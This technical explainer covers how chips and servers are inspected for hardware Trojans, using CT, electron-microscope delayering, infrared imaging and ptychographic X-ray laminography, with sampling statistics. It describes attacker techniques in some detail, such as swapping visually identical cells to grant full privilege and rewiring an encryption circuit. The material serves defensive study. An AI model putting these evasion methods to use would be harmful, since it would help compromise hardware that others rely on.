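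The chips in this 2016 experiment stored one or two bits in each memory cell. Many newer chips store three or four, with smaller differences in charge between values, so they may tolerate less radiation. Firmware corrupted by the X-rays could also look as if someone had tampered with it. An inspector should copy the firmware before and after the scan, so that any errors the X-rays caused are easy to recognise.

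Sharma and colleagues found that low-energy photons did most of the damage. Of the energies they tested, 12 keV corrupted the data fastest. A 0.3 mm copper filter reduced the dose rate by a factor of 20 and prevented errors for nine hours. Low-energy photons rarely get through a dense board, so the image should lose little detail without them. But Gupta and colleagues found that copper filters made their images very poor. The best filter probably depends on the board and the machine, so an inspector should test filters on a spare unit.

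Omron similarly used an aluminium filter, which, together with the shorter scan, cut the dose to each board to 23% of the older machine's. Faster scans therefore raise throughput and lower the dose, provided the speed doesn't come from a stronger beam. Doses also add up, so a buyer should ask how often the factory has already X-rayed a board.

### The pagers that passed an X-ray check

In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon in an Israeli operation against the armed group Hezbollah, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people and wounded thousands. In their reports on the O.MG scan, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot cited the pagers as an example of what an undetected supply-chain attack can do.

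The pagers weaken the case for buying scanners, because they had reportedly passed an X-ray check. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners after receiving them in February 2024, and that nobody reported anything suspicious. The sources were anonymous and the images are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operators overlooked a visible difference.

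According to the same reporting, the hidden material had very low contrast on X-ray. Higher resolution does not necessarily solve this. Smaller voxels can separate two closely spaced wires, but two materials that absorb X-rays almost equally will appear almost the same shade of grey at any voxel size. The O.MG cable was much easier to detect because its antenna, chips and wires contained metal.

Hezbollah also had no genuine pager to compare with its own. The product was new, and The Japan Times (2024) reported that the agents behind it created fake online stores, pages and posts to make it look established. Lumafield, by contrast, could compare the O.MG cable with an ordinary one that anybody can buy.

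A buyer of standard servers is better placed than Hezbollah was, because thousands of unrelated customers own the same model and some could supply a unit for comparison. A company that orders a custom board for its own data centres cannot borrow one from another customer. It can compare the finished boards with its own design files, but it has no independent reference for any custom part whose internal design the supplier keeps secret.

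## Taking sampled chips apart under the electron microscope

CT can show the outline of a die and the wires leading to it, but not the circuit on the die. An electron microscope can show the circuit's individual wires and logic gates, but the laboratory has to destroy the chip to reach them, so a buyer can submit only a few samples from a delivery.

### How a laboratory strips a chip

The transistors sit at the surface of the silicon, under ten or more layers of metal wiring. Short metal plugs called vias connect one layer to the next. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the sample and records those that come back. Dense metals scatter more electrons than silicon does, so vias appear as bright dots. The beam reaches only a thin layer at the surface, so the laboratory has to uncover each layer before photographing it.

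The traditional method is delayering. A technician opens the package and, working from the top down, polishes or etches away one layer of wiring at a time and photographs what is underneath. Software joins thousands of images into a map of each layer, stacks the maps and traces the wires from one transistor to the next. In new chips the layers are so thin that slightly uneven polishing also removes part of the next layer.

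DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, started from the back instead. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its name no longer matches any one dimension on the chip. They thinned the silicon to less than 5 micrometres and removed the rest with a gas that stops at the insulation between the transistors. They then wore away the layers above with a beam of argon ions, using the ultraviolet light coming off the surface to identify which material the beam had reached.

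An analyst needs a reference to compare the images against, because nobody could pick out one malicious gate among a million by eye. A second chip from the same production run may carry the same change, so the usual reference is the design file that the chip's designer sent to the foundry. This comparison is reliable only if the file itself is free of malicious changes.

A server buyer can't do this work alone, because chip designers rarely share their layouts. Steffen Becker, who co-led a German study of the method, told COMPAMED, a trade fair's magazine, that the work would suit a specialist company hired by the designer.

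### Forty changes on four chips

That study was *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). Thorben Moos had designed four chips for his doctoral research, one each at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes. The team could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each file differed from its chip in ten places. His colleagues had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

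Designers assemble digital chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform one simple logical operation. Filler cells occupy the gaps. In four places on each chip, the altered file showed filler where the chip had a working cell, as if somebody had added circuitry. In the other six places, the file listed a different type of cell from the one on the chip.

The team milled and etched each chip from the back until they reached the cells, then photographed that layer. Their software stitched the images together, lined them up with the design file and cropped out an image of each cell. It searched the filler positions for vias, which should not be there. It compared each remaining cell with a reference image of the same cell type and, where necessary, compared only the via patterns.

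| Node | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

They found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. If an analyst needs a minute to check each one, checking all 517 takes less than nine hours, which is short compared with the imaging time.

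All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the team found three of six. Six trials are too few to give a reliable rate, and the true detection rate on that chip could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Even on the larger nodes, where the team found all 18 replaced cells, the true detection rate could be as low as 85%.

The images also covered only the layer of cells. If an attacker kept every cell in place and changed only the wires above, the chip would pass. Finding such a change requires full delayering, which takes far longer.

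### Cells that look alike

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., March 2026) reanalyzes the same images. It covers no new chips, and three of its six authors had worked on the original study, so it is not an independent replication.

The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. Their software then flagged any cell whose vias matched another type better than the type named in the file.

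| Node | Replaced cells found, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2023 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

Becker had suggested that better software or a better microscope, which he called a multi-million-dollar investment, might catch the three changes that the first method missed. The new method caught all three with better software alone, and it ran on a laptop. At 65 nm, though, it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

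A more serious problem is that Moos had placed his changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cell types that have the same width but different functions. They scored each pair by the share of vias that match, with 1 meaning identical patterns. The 28 nm chip had five pairs that scored 1, the 90 and 40 nm chips had one each, and the closest pair on the 65 nm chip scored 0.97.

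Most of the close matches are logical opposites. For instance, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter flips it. At 28 nm, some buffers and inverters have the same vias in the same places, so an attacker can swap one for the other without moving a wire.

To show what this could do, the team altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected memory. They never manufactured the altered chips, and they concede that the change would become obvious as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A version that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more swaps, and each one would limit the attacker's choice of look-alike cells.

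Designers can prevent this in chips that aren't yet in production, with little effect on area or power. When the team barred the nine problem cell types from the 28 nm design, the chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer replace a cell that looked the same.

An attacker with control of the manufacturing process could also change the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves. Ordinary electron microscope images do not show this change. Some special techniques do, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and hard to apply evenly across a whole die.

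### From 28 nanometres to an AI chip

Manufacturers make current AI accelerators on processes they call 4 nm or 3 nm, several generations beyond the 28 nm chip that was the most advanced in the study. Dorschel and colleagues found that the average pair of cells scored 0.5 for similarity at 28 nm, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 at the larger nodes, and they expect cells to become still more alike as they shrink. The trend is uncertain because they had only one 28 nm cell library. But their explanation, that tighter packing forces designers to use more regular patterns, is plausible for newer nodes too.

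Large chips also take a long time to image. Puschner's team took 36 hours to image 0.96 mm² of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of the main die of Nvidia's H100, which covers 814 mm². Pixels half as wide, which would still be coarse for a 4 nm chip, would raise that to 14 years.

Multi-beam microscopes are much faster, and DiBattista and colleagues have shown that a laboratory can delayer an entire 10 nm chip. A well-equipped laboratory could therefore probably image a current accelerator. Sorting through the results might be harder. Even at the 28 nm chip's density, a die of 814 mm² would contain about 1.2 billion cells. At the 2023 false alarm rate, the software would flag about 300,000 of them, and checking each for a minute would take about 5,000 hours. The software would need to be far more accurate for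 routine use on chips this size.

### How many chips to destroy

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a large lot is altered and a laboratory examines $n$ chips chosen at random. Each chip is clean with probability $1-f$, so all $n$ are clean with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

and the number of samples needed to reach a given $P$ is

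$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

For $P$ = 95% and a small $f$, this is roughly $3/f$.

| Share of the lot altered | Chance with 5 samples | Chance with 299 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 97% | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 3% | 29,956 |

Becker told COMPAMED that checking a few random chips could rule out Trojans in a batch with high probability. This is true if the attacker altered most of the batch. If only 1% of the chips are altered, five samples will miss them 95% of the time.

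The last row assumes a lot much larger than the sample. If a lot contains 10,000 chips and one is altered, the chance of drawing it is $n/10{,}000$. A buyer who wanted a 95% chance of drawing it would have to destroy 9,500 chips, leaving 500.

Destroying 299 AI accelerators at $30,000 each would cost about $9 million before laboratory fees. For chips as small as the 28 nm one in the study, the imaging alone would occupy one microscope for about 15 months. If all 299 were clean, the buyer could be 95% confident that less than 1% of the lot was altered, but a lot of 10,000 could still contain almost 100 altered chips.

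The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises one only with probability $d$, then $f$ becomes $fd$, and with $d$ = 50% the number of samples needed rises from 299 to 598. This holds only if the misses vary from chip to chip, as they would if dust caused them. If the attacker swapped two cells that look identical, examining more chips will not reveal the change.

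Sampling works well against changes to a whole production run. Somebody who alters the layout before the foundry makes its masks alters every chip, so one sample is enough if the change is visible. An insider who uses a separate mask on some of the wafers (the silicon discs on which a foundry prints many dies) is harder to catch. If one wafer in a batch of 25 is altered, $f$ is 4% and random sampling needs 74 chips. But if the foundry recorded which wafer each chip came from, the laboratory could take one chip from each wafer, and those 25 samples would be sure to include an altered one.

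Sampling is very unlikely to catch a single targeted device, such as a server that an agency intercepts to fit a FIREWALK socket. It cannot catch the device if the agency intercepts it after the laboratory has drawn the sample.

A supplier who knows which chips the laboratory will test can make sure those chips are clean. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on an online forum, proposes registering every chip publicly and using a public source of random numbers to pick which ones to test. The same source would assign the remaining chips to buyers. A manufacturer could still put an altered chip in the lot, but could not choose which customer received it.

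The notes also question how far the laboratory can be trusted, since its analysis takes apart the chips that were the original evidence. They suggest testing the laboratory by mixing in chips with known alterations, or doing the analysis in public, as in some election recounts. The workshop did not settle on a complete procedure.

### The chip that goes into the server

Even if the sampling works well, the buyer installs a chip that nobody has examined. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes this as a gap between the "time of check" and the "time of use", terms borrowed from software security. Methods that leave the chip intact may not close the gap either. X-ray ptychography, for example, needs an X-ray source the size of a building, so the chip has to be shipped there and back, and somebody could swap it on the way. Seals like those the NSA used in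 1984 would reduce that risk but not remove it.

Huang's partial answer is to inspect the chip after assembly, on its own circuit board. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light at about 1,000 to 1,100 nm. Ordinary camera sensors can detect some of this light without the filter that normally blocks it. In many modern packages, the die lies face down with its back exposed. Infrared light shone on the back passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest metal layer and returns to the camera.

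At 1,000 nm a sensor may have a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 mm of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light, so the image is around 100 times fainter than an ordinary photograph. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for this.

Resolution is a harder limit. The smallest detail that a lens can separate is roughly

$$\frac{0.61\,\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a wavelength of 1,000 nm and an aperture of 0.8, Adato, Uyar and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging*, put the limit at about 750 nm. Huang's 2023 images had pixels of 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres. They clearly showed blocks of memory and the circuits around the edge of the chip, but not individual logic gates at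 28 nm.

Adato and colleagues proposed using infrared light to identify gates that are too small to see clearly. Different types of gate reflect the light differently, so five measurements at various wavelengths and polarisations could tell them apart. In their simulation of a 45 nm chip, the method identified six types of gate with nearly 90% accuracy. But at a 10% error rate, it would mislabel 100,000 gates in a million, so it would need to be much more accurate to expose a Trojan of a few gates.

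### IRIS since 2023

Huang composed and focused the first images by hand and picked the sharp ones from dozens of blurred ones. A year later the process was automatic. The new machine images a whole chip in minutes, at seconds per square millimetre, according to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios. bunnie's *IRIS*, the slides for a talk in December 2024, puts the cost of a manual setup at less than €300 and an automatic one at about €5,000. Huang expects owners of the automatic machines to publish reference images, so that people with manual setups can compare their own chips with them.

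The images show less detail on chips made at smaller nodes. On a 130 nm chip, Huang could see each gate as a fuzzy blob and had a reasonable chance of counting them all. On a 22 nm chip, a gate could be only a few pixels across. Huang estimated that an inspector could still notice the addition of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The back of that chip was unpolished, so a polished one should give a better image. In the slides, Huang called additions of 10 to 100 gates "probably detectable", but was still trying to train software to count gates. These are one engineer's estimates, and much weaker evidence than the blind test by Puschner and colleagues.

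Huang wants to combine the infrared images with an electrical test called a scan chain, which chip makers already use to find manufacturing defects. The tester loads a pattern of bits into the chip's registers, lets the logic run for one step and reads out the result. This could catch a swapped buffer and inverter, which no infrared image would show. A Trojan could evade the test by detecting it and returning the right answers, but that would take extra gates, and IRIS limits how many an attacker can hide. Getting access to the scan chain is difficult because manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often disable the chain permanently before they sell the chip.

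Some attacks add no gates. Huang's slides describe an encryption circuit that should scramble data in 14 rounds but is rewired so that only two affect the result. The circuit still takes as long as before and can decrypt its own output. The change would not show in the infrared image or in the images of the cell layer that Puschner's team used.

The chip's packaging has to suit the method too. IRIS doesn't work through plastic, paint or film, and Huang warns in his slides that the heavily doped silicon used by Intel scatters too much light. *Our Campaign Has Launched!* announces that Huang began taking orders in March 2026 for a board with a chip meant for this kind of inspection. TSMC makes this security chip, the Baochip-1x, at 22 nm. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* describes its design as mostly open, so its owners have more to compare an image with than owners of an ordinary security chip.

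IRIS is less promising for AI accelerators. Many have an exposed die under the heat sink, so an inspector who had already removed the heat sink for a CT scan could take infrared images with little extra work. At five seconds per square millimetre, imaging an H100's main die would take just over an hour. But a pixel 1.1 micrometres wide would cover several dozen of the smallest gates on a 4 nm chip. IRIS could show that the die was the right model and had the right blocks of memory, which would expose a relabelled chip or a large addition, but it would miss a small Trojan. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also put power wiring on the back of the die, where it would block the infrared light.

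## Ptychographic X-ray laminography of processors

X-rays pass through all of a chip's layers, so a laboratory can image the wiring without removing any of them. Their wavelength is short enough to reveal details of a few nanometres. But no available X-ray lens can resolve structures that small, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Ptychography therefore computes the image instead of forming it with a lens.

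Holler's group at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland has applied the method to chips with researchers from ETH Zurich and the University of Southern California (USC), developing ptychographic X-ray laminography for flat samples such as a die. Anthony Levi of USC and Gabriel Aeppli of PSI started the project partly to look for hardware Trojans. Levi and Aeppli (2022) predicted in *The Naked Chip* that no "fiendish trick" would stay hidden once more people had access to the technique. But the group's main 3D scans each covered less than a tenth of a square millimetre.

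### How a calculation replaces the lens

The method needs coherent X-rays, whose waves stay in step across the beam as in a laser. PSI produces them at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron that accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and bends their path with magnets. The researchers scanned the chips with 6.2 keV photons, which have a wavelength of about 0.2 nanometres.

A patterned disc called a Fresnel zone plate narrows the beam to a spot a few micrometres wide. Waves scattered by different wires in the chip interfere with one another and spread into a speckled diffraction pattern, which a detector about 7 metres away records. The stage then moves the chip by less than the width of the spot, and the detector records the next pattern. *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes an early flat scan with a spot 10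 micrometres wide, an average step of 3.5 micrometres and almost 12,000 patterns.

The detector measures how strong the waves are but not their phase, which is where their crests and troughs fall. Without the phase, the software cannot simply trace the waves back to the chip. For the spot at position $r_j$, the measured pattern is

$$I_j(q) = \left|\mathcal{F}\{P(r-r_j)\,O(r)\}\right|^2$$

where $P$ describes the beam, $O$ describes what the chip does to the wave at each point, and the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ describes how the wave spreads on its way to the detector. The software has to find $O$ and usually $P$ as well. It does this by repeated correction:

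1. It starts with a guess for $O$ and $P$ and calculates the wave that should reach the detector from one spot.
2. It keeps the calculated phase but replaces the calculated strength with the measured one, the square root of $I_j$.
3. It traces the corrected wave back to the chip and adjusts $O$ and $P$ to fit.
4. It does the same for the other spots, then goes through them all again until the calculated patterns match the measured ones.

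This works because the spots overlap. A wrong phase might fit one pattern, but it also has to fit the patterns from neighbouring spots that cover the same patch of chip. In *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), the standard reconstruction takes 1,000 rounds of correction for each viewing angle.

Recovering the phase also makes small wires easier to see. A copper wire 100 nanometres thick absorbs only about 1% of a 6.2 keV beam, but it shifts the beam's phase by about 8 degrees, which changes the diffraction pattern much more than the absorption does.

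The pixel size of the finished image is roughly

$$\Delta = \frac{\lambda z}{D}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $z$ the distance to the detector and $D$ the width of the recorded pattern. With $\lambda$ = 0.2 nanometres, $z$ = 7 metres and $D$ = 11 cm, $\Delta$ is about 13 nanometres. The spot can therefore be hundreds of times wider than the smallest detail in the image. The software does need to know where each spot fell, however, and an error larger than the intended resolution blurs the result.

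### Why a flat chip needs a tilted axis

Each set of overlapping spots gives a flat image, or projection, with all the layers superimposed. To separate the layers, the researchers need projections from many angles. In ordinary tomography the sample turns about an axis at right angles to the beam, which suits a narrow cylinder. A flat chip would turn edge-on to the beam, and the X-rays would have to cross its full width, but at 6.2 keV they penetrate only about 30 micrometres of silicon.

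The problem starts well before the chip is edge-on. If the chip has thickness $t$ and its surface is tilted by an angle $\alpha$ from facing the beam, the X-rays travel through

$$t_{\text{eff}} = \frac{t}{\cos\alpha}$$

of material. For a chip 20 micrometres thick, this is 41 micrometres at 61 degrees but 230 micrometres at 85 degrees. About 28% of the beam gets through the silicon in the first case and less than 0.1% in the second.

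In *LamNI*, Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues (2020) describe the microscope they built to avoid this. The rotation axis is perpendicular to the chip's surface and tilted by 61 degrees from the beam. As the chip turns through a full circle, the beam enters from every side at the same slant, so it always crosses the same thickness. The microscope can cover 12 by 12 mm by joining smaller scans. Lasers track the chip's position, and in a test the remaining position errors were about 4 nanometres.

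Software then aligns the projections and combines them into a three-dimensional image, much as in CT. The image is incomplete because the chip never turns edge-on. The missing information forms a cone around the rotation axis, with a half-angle of $90-61=29$ degrees. The cone covers $1-\cos 29°$, or about an eighth, of all directions. Tomography limited to tilts of 61 degrees either way would miss about a third.

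The missing cone mainly blurs the image vertically, the direction in which an inspector has to tell one layer of wiring from the next. In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019) partly filled in the missing data by making assumptions about the materials and favoring smooth regions with sharp edges, but the vertical resolution was still worse than the horizontal.

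### The scans of 2017, 2019 and 2024

For the 2017 experiment, the team paid about $50 for an Intel Pentium G3260, a processor made with a 22-nanometre process. The researchers removed the package, cut out a cylinder about 10 micrometres wide with an ion beam and scanned it by tomography. *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* (Holler, 2017) reports a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. The image showed copper wires 45 nanometres wide and the transistors beneath them. Collecting the data took about a day, according to *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (Robinson, 2017). The team later sliced the sample and photographed it with an electron microscope, and the two sets of images agreed well.

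In 2019 the new laminography microscope made the cylinder unnecessary. The team mounted a whole 16-nanometre chip, 2.5 mm square, and scanned part of it at low resolution. They then scanned a circle 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres in the same instrument. The second scan took about 1.4 million diffraction patterns from 2,872 angles. It was sharp enough to show every layer of wiring, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*.

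The group's resolution had barely improved since 2017, and in 2021 Holler, Manuel Guizar-Sicairos and Tomas Aidukas began looking for the cause. When they shortened the exposures, the diffraction patterns became sharper, which meant that the beam was wobbling. But a short exposure collected too few photons for a good image. They solved this with burst ptychography, recording many short frames at each spot. Software works out where the beam was in each frame and adds together those with the beam in the same place. In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues used frames of a few milliseconds and corrected movements of about 20 nanometres.

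Finer resolution also reduces the depth of field, the thickness of material that stays in focus. Depth of field shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 15 to 4 nanometres cuts it about 14-fold. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) extended the depth of field at least tenfold with an algorithm that accounts for how waves spread inside the sample.

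The scan, published in 2024, reached a resolution of 4 nanometres. The sample came from a commercial AMD processor, according to eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new x-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* identifies the processor as a Ryzen, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes with a 7-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware also calls the scan laminography, but PSI's photograph shows a fragment less than 5 micrometres wide on a pin, which is how the group prepares samples for tomography. Data collection took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

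| Scan | Chip | Part imaged | Resolution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, tomography | Intel Pentium G3260, 22 nm | Cylinder about 10 micrometres wide | 14.6 nm | About 1 day |
| 2019, laminography, overview | General-purpose logic, 16 nm | 300 by 300 micrometres | 500 nm | 30 hours |
| 2019, laminography, close-up | The same chip | Circle 40 micrometres wide, in an image 7.8 micrometres deep | 18.9 nm | 60 hours |
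| 2024, tomography with bursts | AMD Ryzen, 7 nm | Fragment less than 5 micrometres wide | 4 nm | 40 hours |

These figures are half-period resolutions, the convention that Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe use. An image with a resolution of 19 nanometres can just separate wires 19 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width. The narrowest wires on a new processor are 10 to 20 nanometres wide, so they would be hard to distinguish in the 2019 close-up, but the 2024 scan should show them clearly.

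### Whether the scan destroys the chip

The developers call their method non-destructive because it shows a circuit's layers without slicing the circuit up. This is true of the X-ray measurement, but PSI acknowledges that the preparation for tomography is destructive, since it requires cutting a tiny piece out of the chip. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) still describes the 4-nanometre result as non-destructive, although the processor it came from could not have worked afterwards.

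Laminography damages the chip much less. The 2019 chip kept all its wiring and transistors, but the researchers polished away the silicon behind them until the chip was 20 micrometres thick. A standard 300 mm wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, so a die from one would lose 97% of its thickness. Without thinning, the slanted beam would have to cross about 1.6 mm of silicon, and almost no 6.2 keV photons would get through. Inspectors would first have to take a packaged processor out of its package.

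Thinning alone does not necessarily stop a circuit from working. Memory makers stack working dies only a few tens of micrometres thick, so a skilled laboratory might be able to thin a processor, scan it and mount it in a new package. The group does not appear to have reported a chip that worked after its scan, and in 2025 Aidukas and colleagues still called imaging a chip while it runs a "future possibility".

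The radiation dose would probably prevent reuse anyway. Suppose the beam in the 2019 close-up delivered 100 million photons a second. At 6.2 keV each, they would carry 0.1 microwatts, or about 0.019 joules over the 53 hours that the 2,872 projections took. The scanned silicon weighed about 59 nanograms. If it absorbed 70% of the energy, the dose would be about 230 million grays, or 23 billion rads. Lumafield's damage thresholds for memory chips are between 5,000 and 50,000 rads, so the dose would be far too high even if this estimate were a thousand times too large. Logic circuits tolerate more radiation than memory, but 23 billion rads would very probably ruin them too.

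Higher photon energies could reduce the need for thinning. At 12.4 keV, X-rays penetrate about 240 micrometres of silicon, eight times as far as at 6.2 keV. But only about 0.1% of the beam would get through a full-thickness die at a slant of 61 degrees, and small wires would show less contrast. *BeST* (2026) used 12.4 keV photons on a microcontroller but still thinned it from the back.

A buyer can therefore use ptychographic laminography on samples but not on the chips that go into servers, and the sampling arithmetic for the electron microscope applies here too. Unlike delayering, the method preserves the sample as evidence. A second laboratory can rescan the same circuit if somebody disputes the result, or look more closely at a region that the first scanned only coarsely.

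### The time for a whole processor

Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, in *Chip Scan*, give the areas and times needed to estimate how long a whole chip would take. The close-up covered a circle with a radius of 20 micrometres, which is about 1,257 square micrometres, in 60 hours. A square centimetre contains 100 million square micrometres, so at the same rate one microscope would need

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{1{,}257} \times 60\ \text{hours} \approx 4.8\ \text{million hours} \approx 545\ \text{years}$$

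The overview covered 90,000 square micrometres in 30 hours. At that rate, a square centimetre would take about 33,000 hours, or 3.8 years.

The main die of a large AI processor such as Nvidia's H100 is much bigger, at 814 mm². It would not fit within the microscope's 12 by 12 mm range, so somebody would have to build a larger stage or cut up the die. The figures in the table don't account for this problem and are based on the microscope running day and night.

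| Scan or forecast | Resolution | 1 cm² | H100 main die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 overview | 500 nm | 3.8 years | 31 years |
| 2019 close-up | 19 nm | 545 years | 4,400 years |
| 2024 scan | 4 nm | At least 23,000 years | At least 190,000 years |
| 2019 close-up with 10,000 times the speed | 19 nm | 20 days | 5 months |
| Levi and Aeppli's forecast for 1 cm² | 250 nm | Under 30 hours | About 10 days |

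The last two rows depend on a large increase in coherent X-rays. Holler and colleagues expected a factor of 100 from better synchrotrons, 10 from accepting a wider range of photon energies and 10 from replacing the zone plate with mirrors, for a combined factor of 10,000. Physics Today reported that the Swiss Light Source's upgrade could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. That fortyfold gain would reduce the 545 years to about 14.

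More photons can speed up the scan only to a point, because the microscope also spends time moving the chip. In the 2019 close-up, each projection took 67 seconds for 485 patterns, or about 0.14 seconds per pattern. The stage takes almost 40 milliseconds to settle after a typical step, so even an infinitely bright beam would make the same sequence of steps only about three and a half times faster. A larger gain requires fewer steps, or a stage that keeps moving while the detector records.

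The volume of data would be another burden. With 13-nanometre voxels, a scan of one square centimetre to the same depth as the 2019 close-up would contain about 355 trillion voxels, or 1.4 petabytes at four bytes per voxel.

Puschner and colleagues imaged 0.96 mm² of a 28 nm chip with an electron microscope in 36 hours. At the rate of the 2019 close-up, an X-ray scan of the same area would take more than five years, over a thousand times as long, though it would show all the wiring, while the electron microscope images showed only the layer of cells.

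Levi and Aeppli agree that scanning a whole chip at the highest resolution is impractical and recommend zooming in on areas of interest. This works well in failure analysis, where an electrical test can often locate the fault, but an inspector looking for a Trojan may not know where it is. An H100 die has about 650,000 times the area of the circle scanned in 2019, and a 500-nanometre overview would not show a Trojan of a few gates, so another method would have to indicate where to look. Lock-in thermography could do so if the Trojan gives off enough heat, since a thermal microscope can locate a warm spot to within about 5 micrometres.

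Flat ptychography is a faster alternative. Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe describe an early scan that covered 500 by 290 micrometres of a chip made with a 110-nanometre process in 70 minutes, at a resolution of 40 nanometres. At that rate, a square centimetre would take about 34 days and an H100 die about nine months. All the layers overlap in such an image, so an altered wire could be hard to recognise, but an inspector could use the image to choose areas for a three-dimensional scan.

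### Comparing the scan with the design file

An inspector cannot tell from an image alone, even a perfect one, which wires belong in a processor. In the 2017 experiment, the team also imaged a detector chip that PSI had designed, and the image matched the design file. They had no design file for the Intel processor, so they could check that its image was accurate but not that the circuit was the one Intel intended.

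Holler and colleagues had the design file for the 16-nanometre chip. They replaced a small part of the lowest metal layer in the file with a false pattern and left the chip unchanged, much as Puschner's team did with its altered files. When they tested whether software could find the mismatch, it did. *Chip Scan* shows one example and reports no detection rate or false alarm rate, so it is much weaker evidence than the search for forty changes under the electron microscope. An attacker would also choose a less conspicuous change than a false patch of wiring.

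A three-dimensional scan includes the wiring above the cells, so it could catch an altered wire that Puschner's team would have missed. Holler and colleagues say the same microscope could also identify doping elements by the X-rays they emit, which might expose a Trojan made by changing the doping. They did not test this on an altered chip.

As with the electron microscope, the chip's designer or a laboratory working for it has to make the comparison. USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019) reports that Levi hopes such scans could become part of certifying chips for business and government equipment. The article also reports that chips have signature features that show how and where they were made. A buyer without the design file could use these features to detect a clone made in another factory, but not a Trojan added at the factory that makes the genuine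 chip.

Holler and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the design, or software trained on similar circuits, to reconstruct an image from fewer projections, which would make scans faster. But if the software fills gaps in the data from the design, it could draw the intended wire where an attacker has put a different one. An inspector looking for Trojans should therefore reconstruct the image without the design file, then compare the two.

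### Synchrotrons and laboratory sources

The group made its chip scans at a synchrotron because fine detail requires many photons. According to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number of photons needed for a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Going from 80 to 19 nanometres therefore takes about 300 times as many. A laboratory source must also be smaller to give a sharper image, and a smaller source produces fewer photons.

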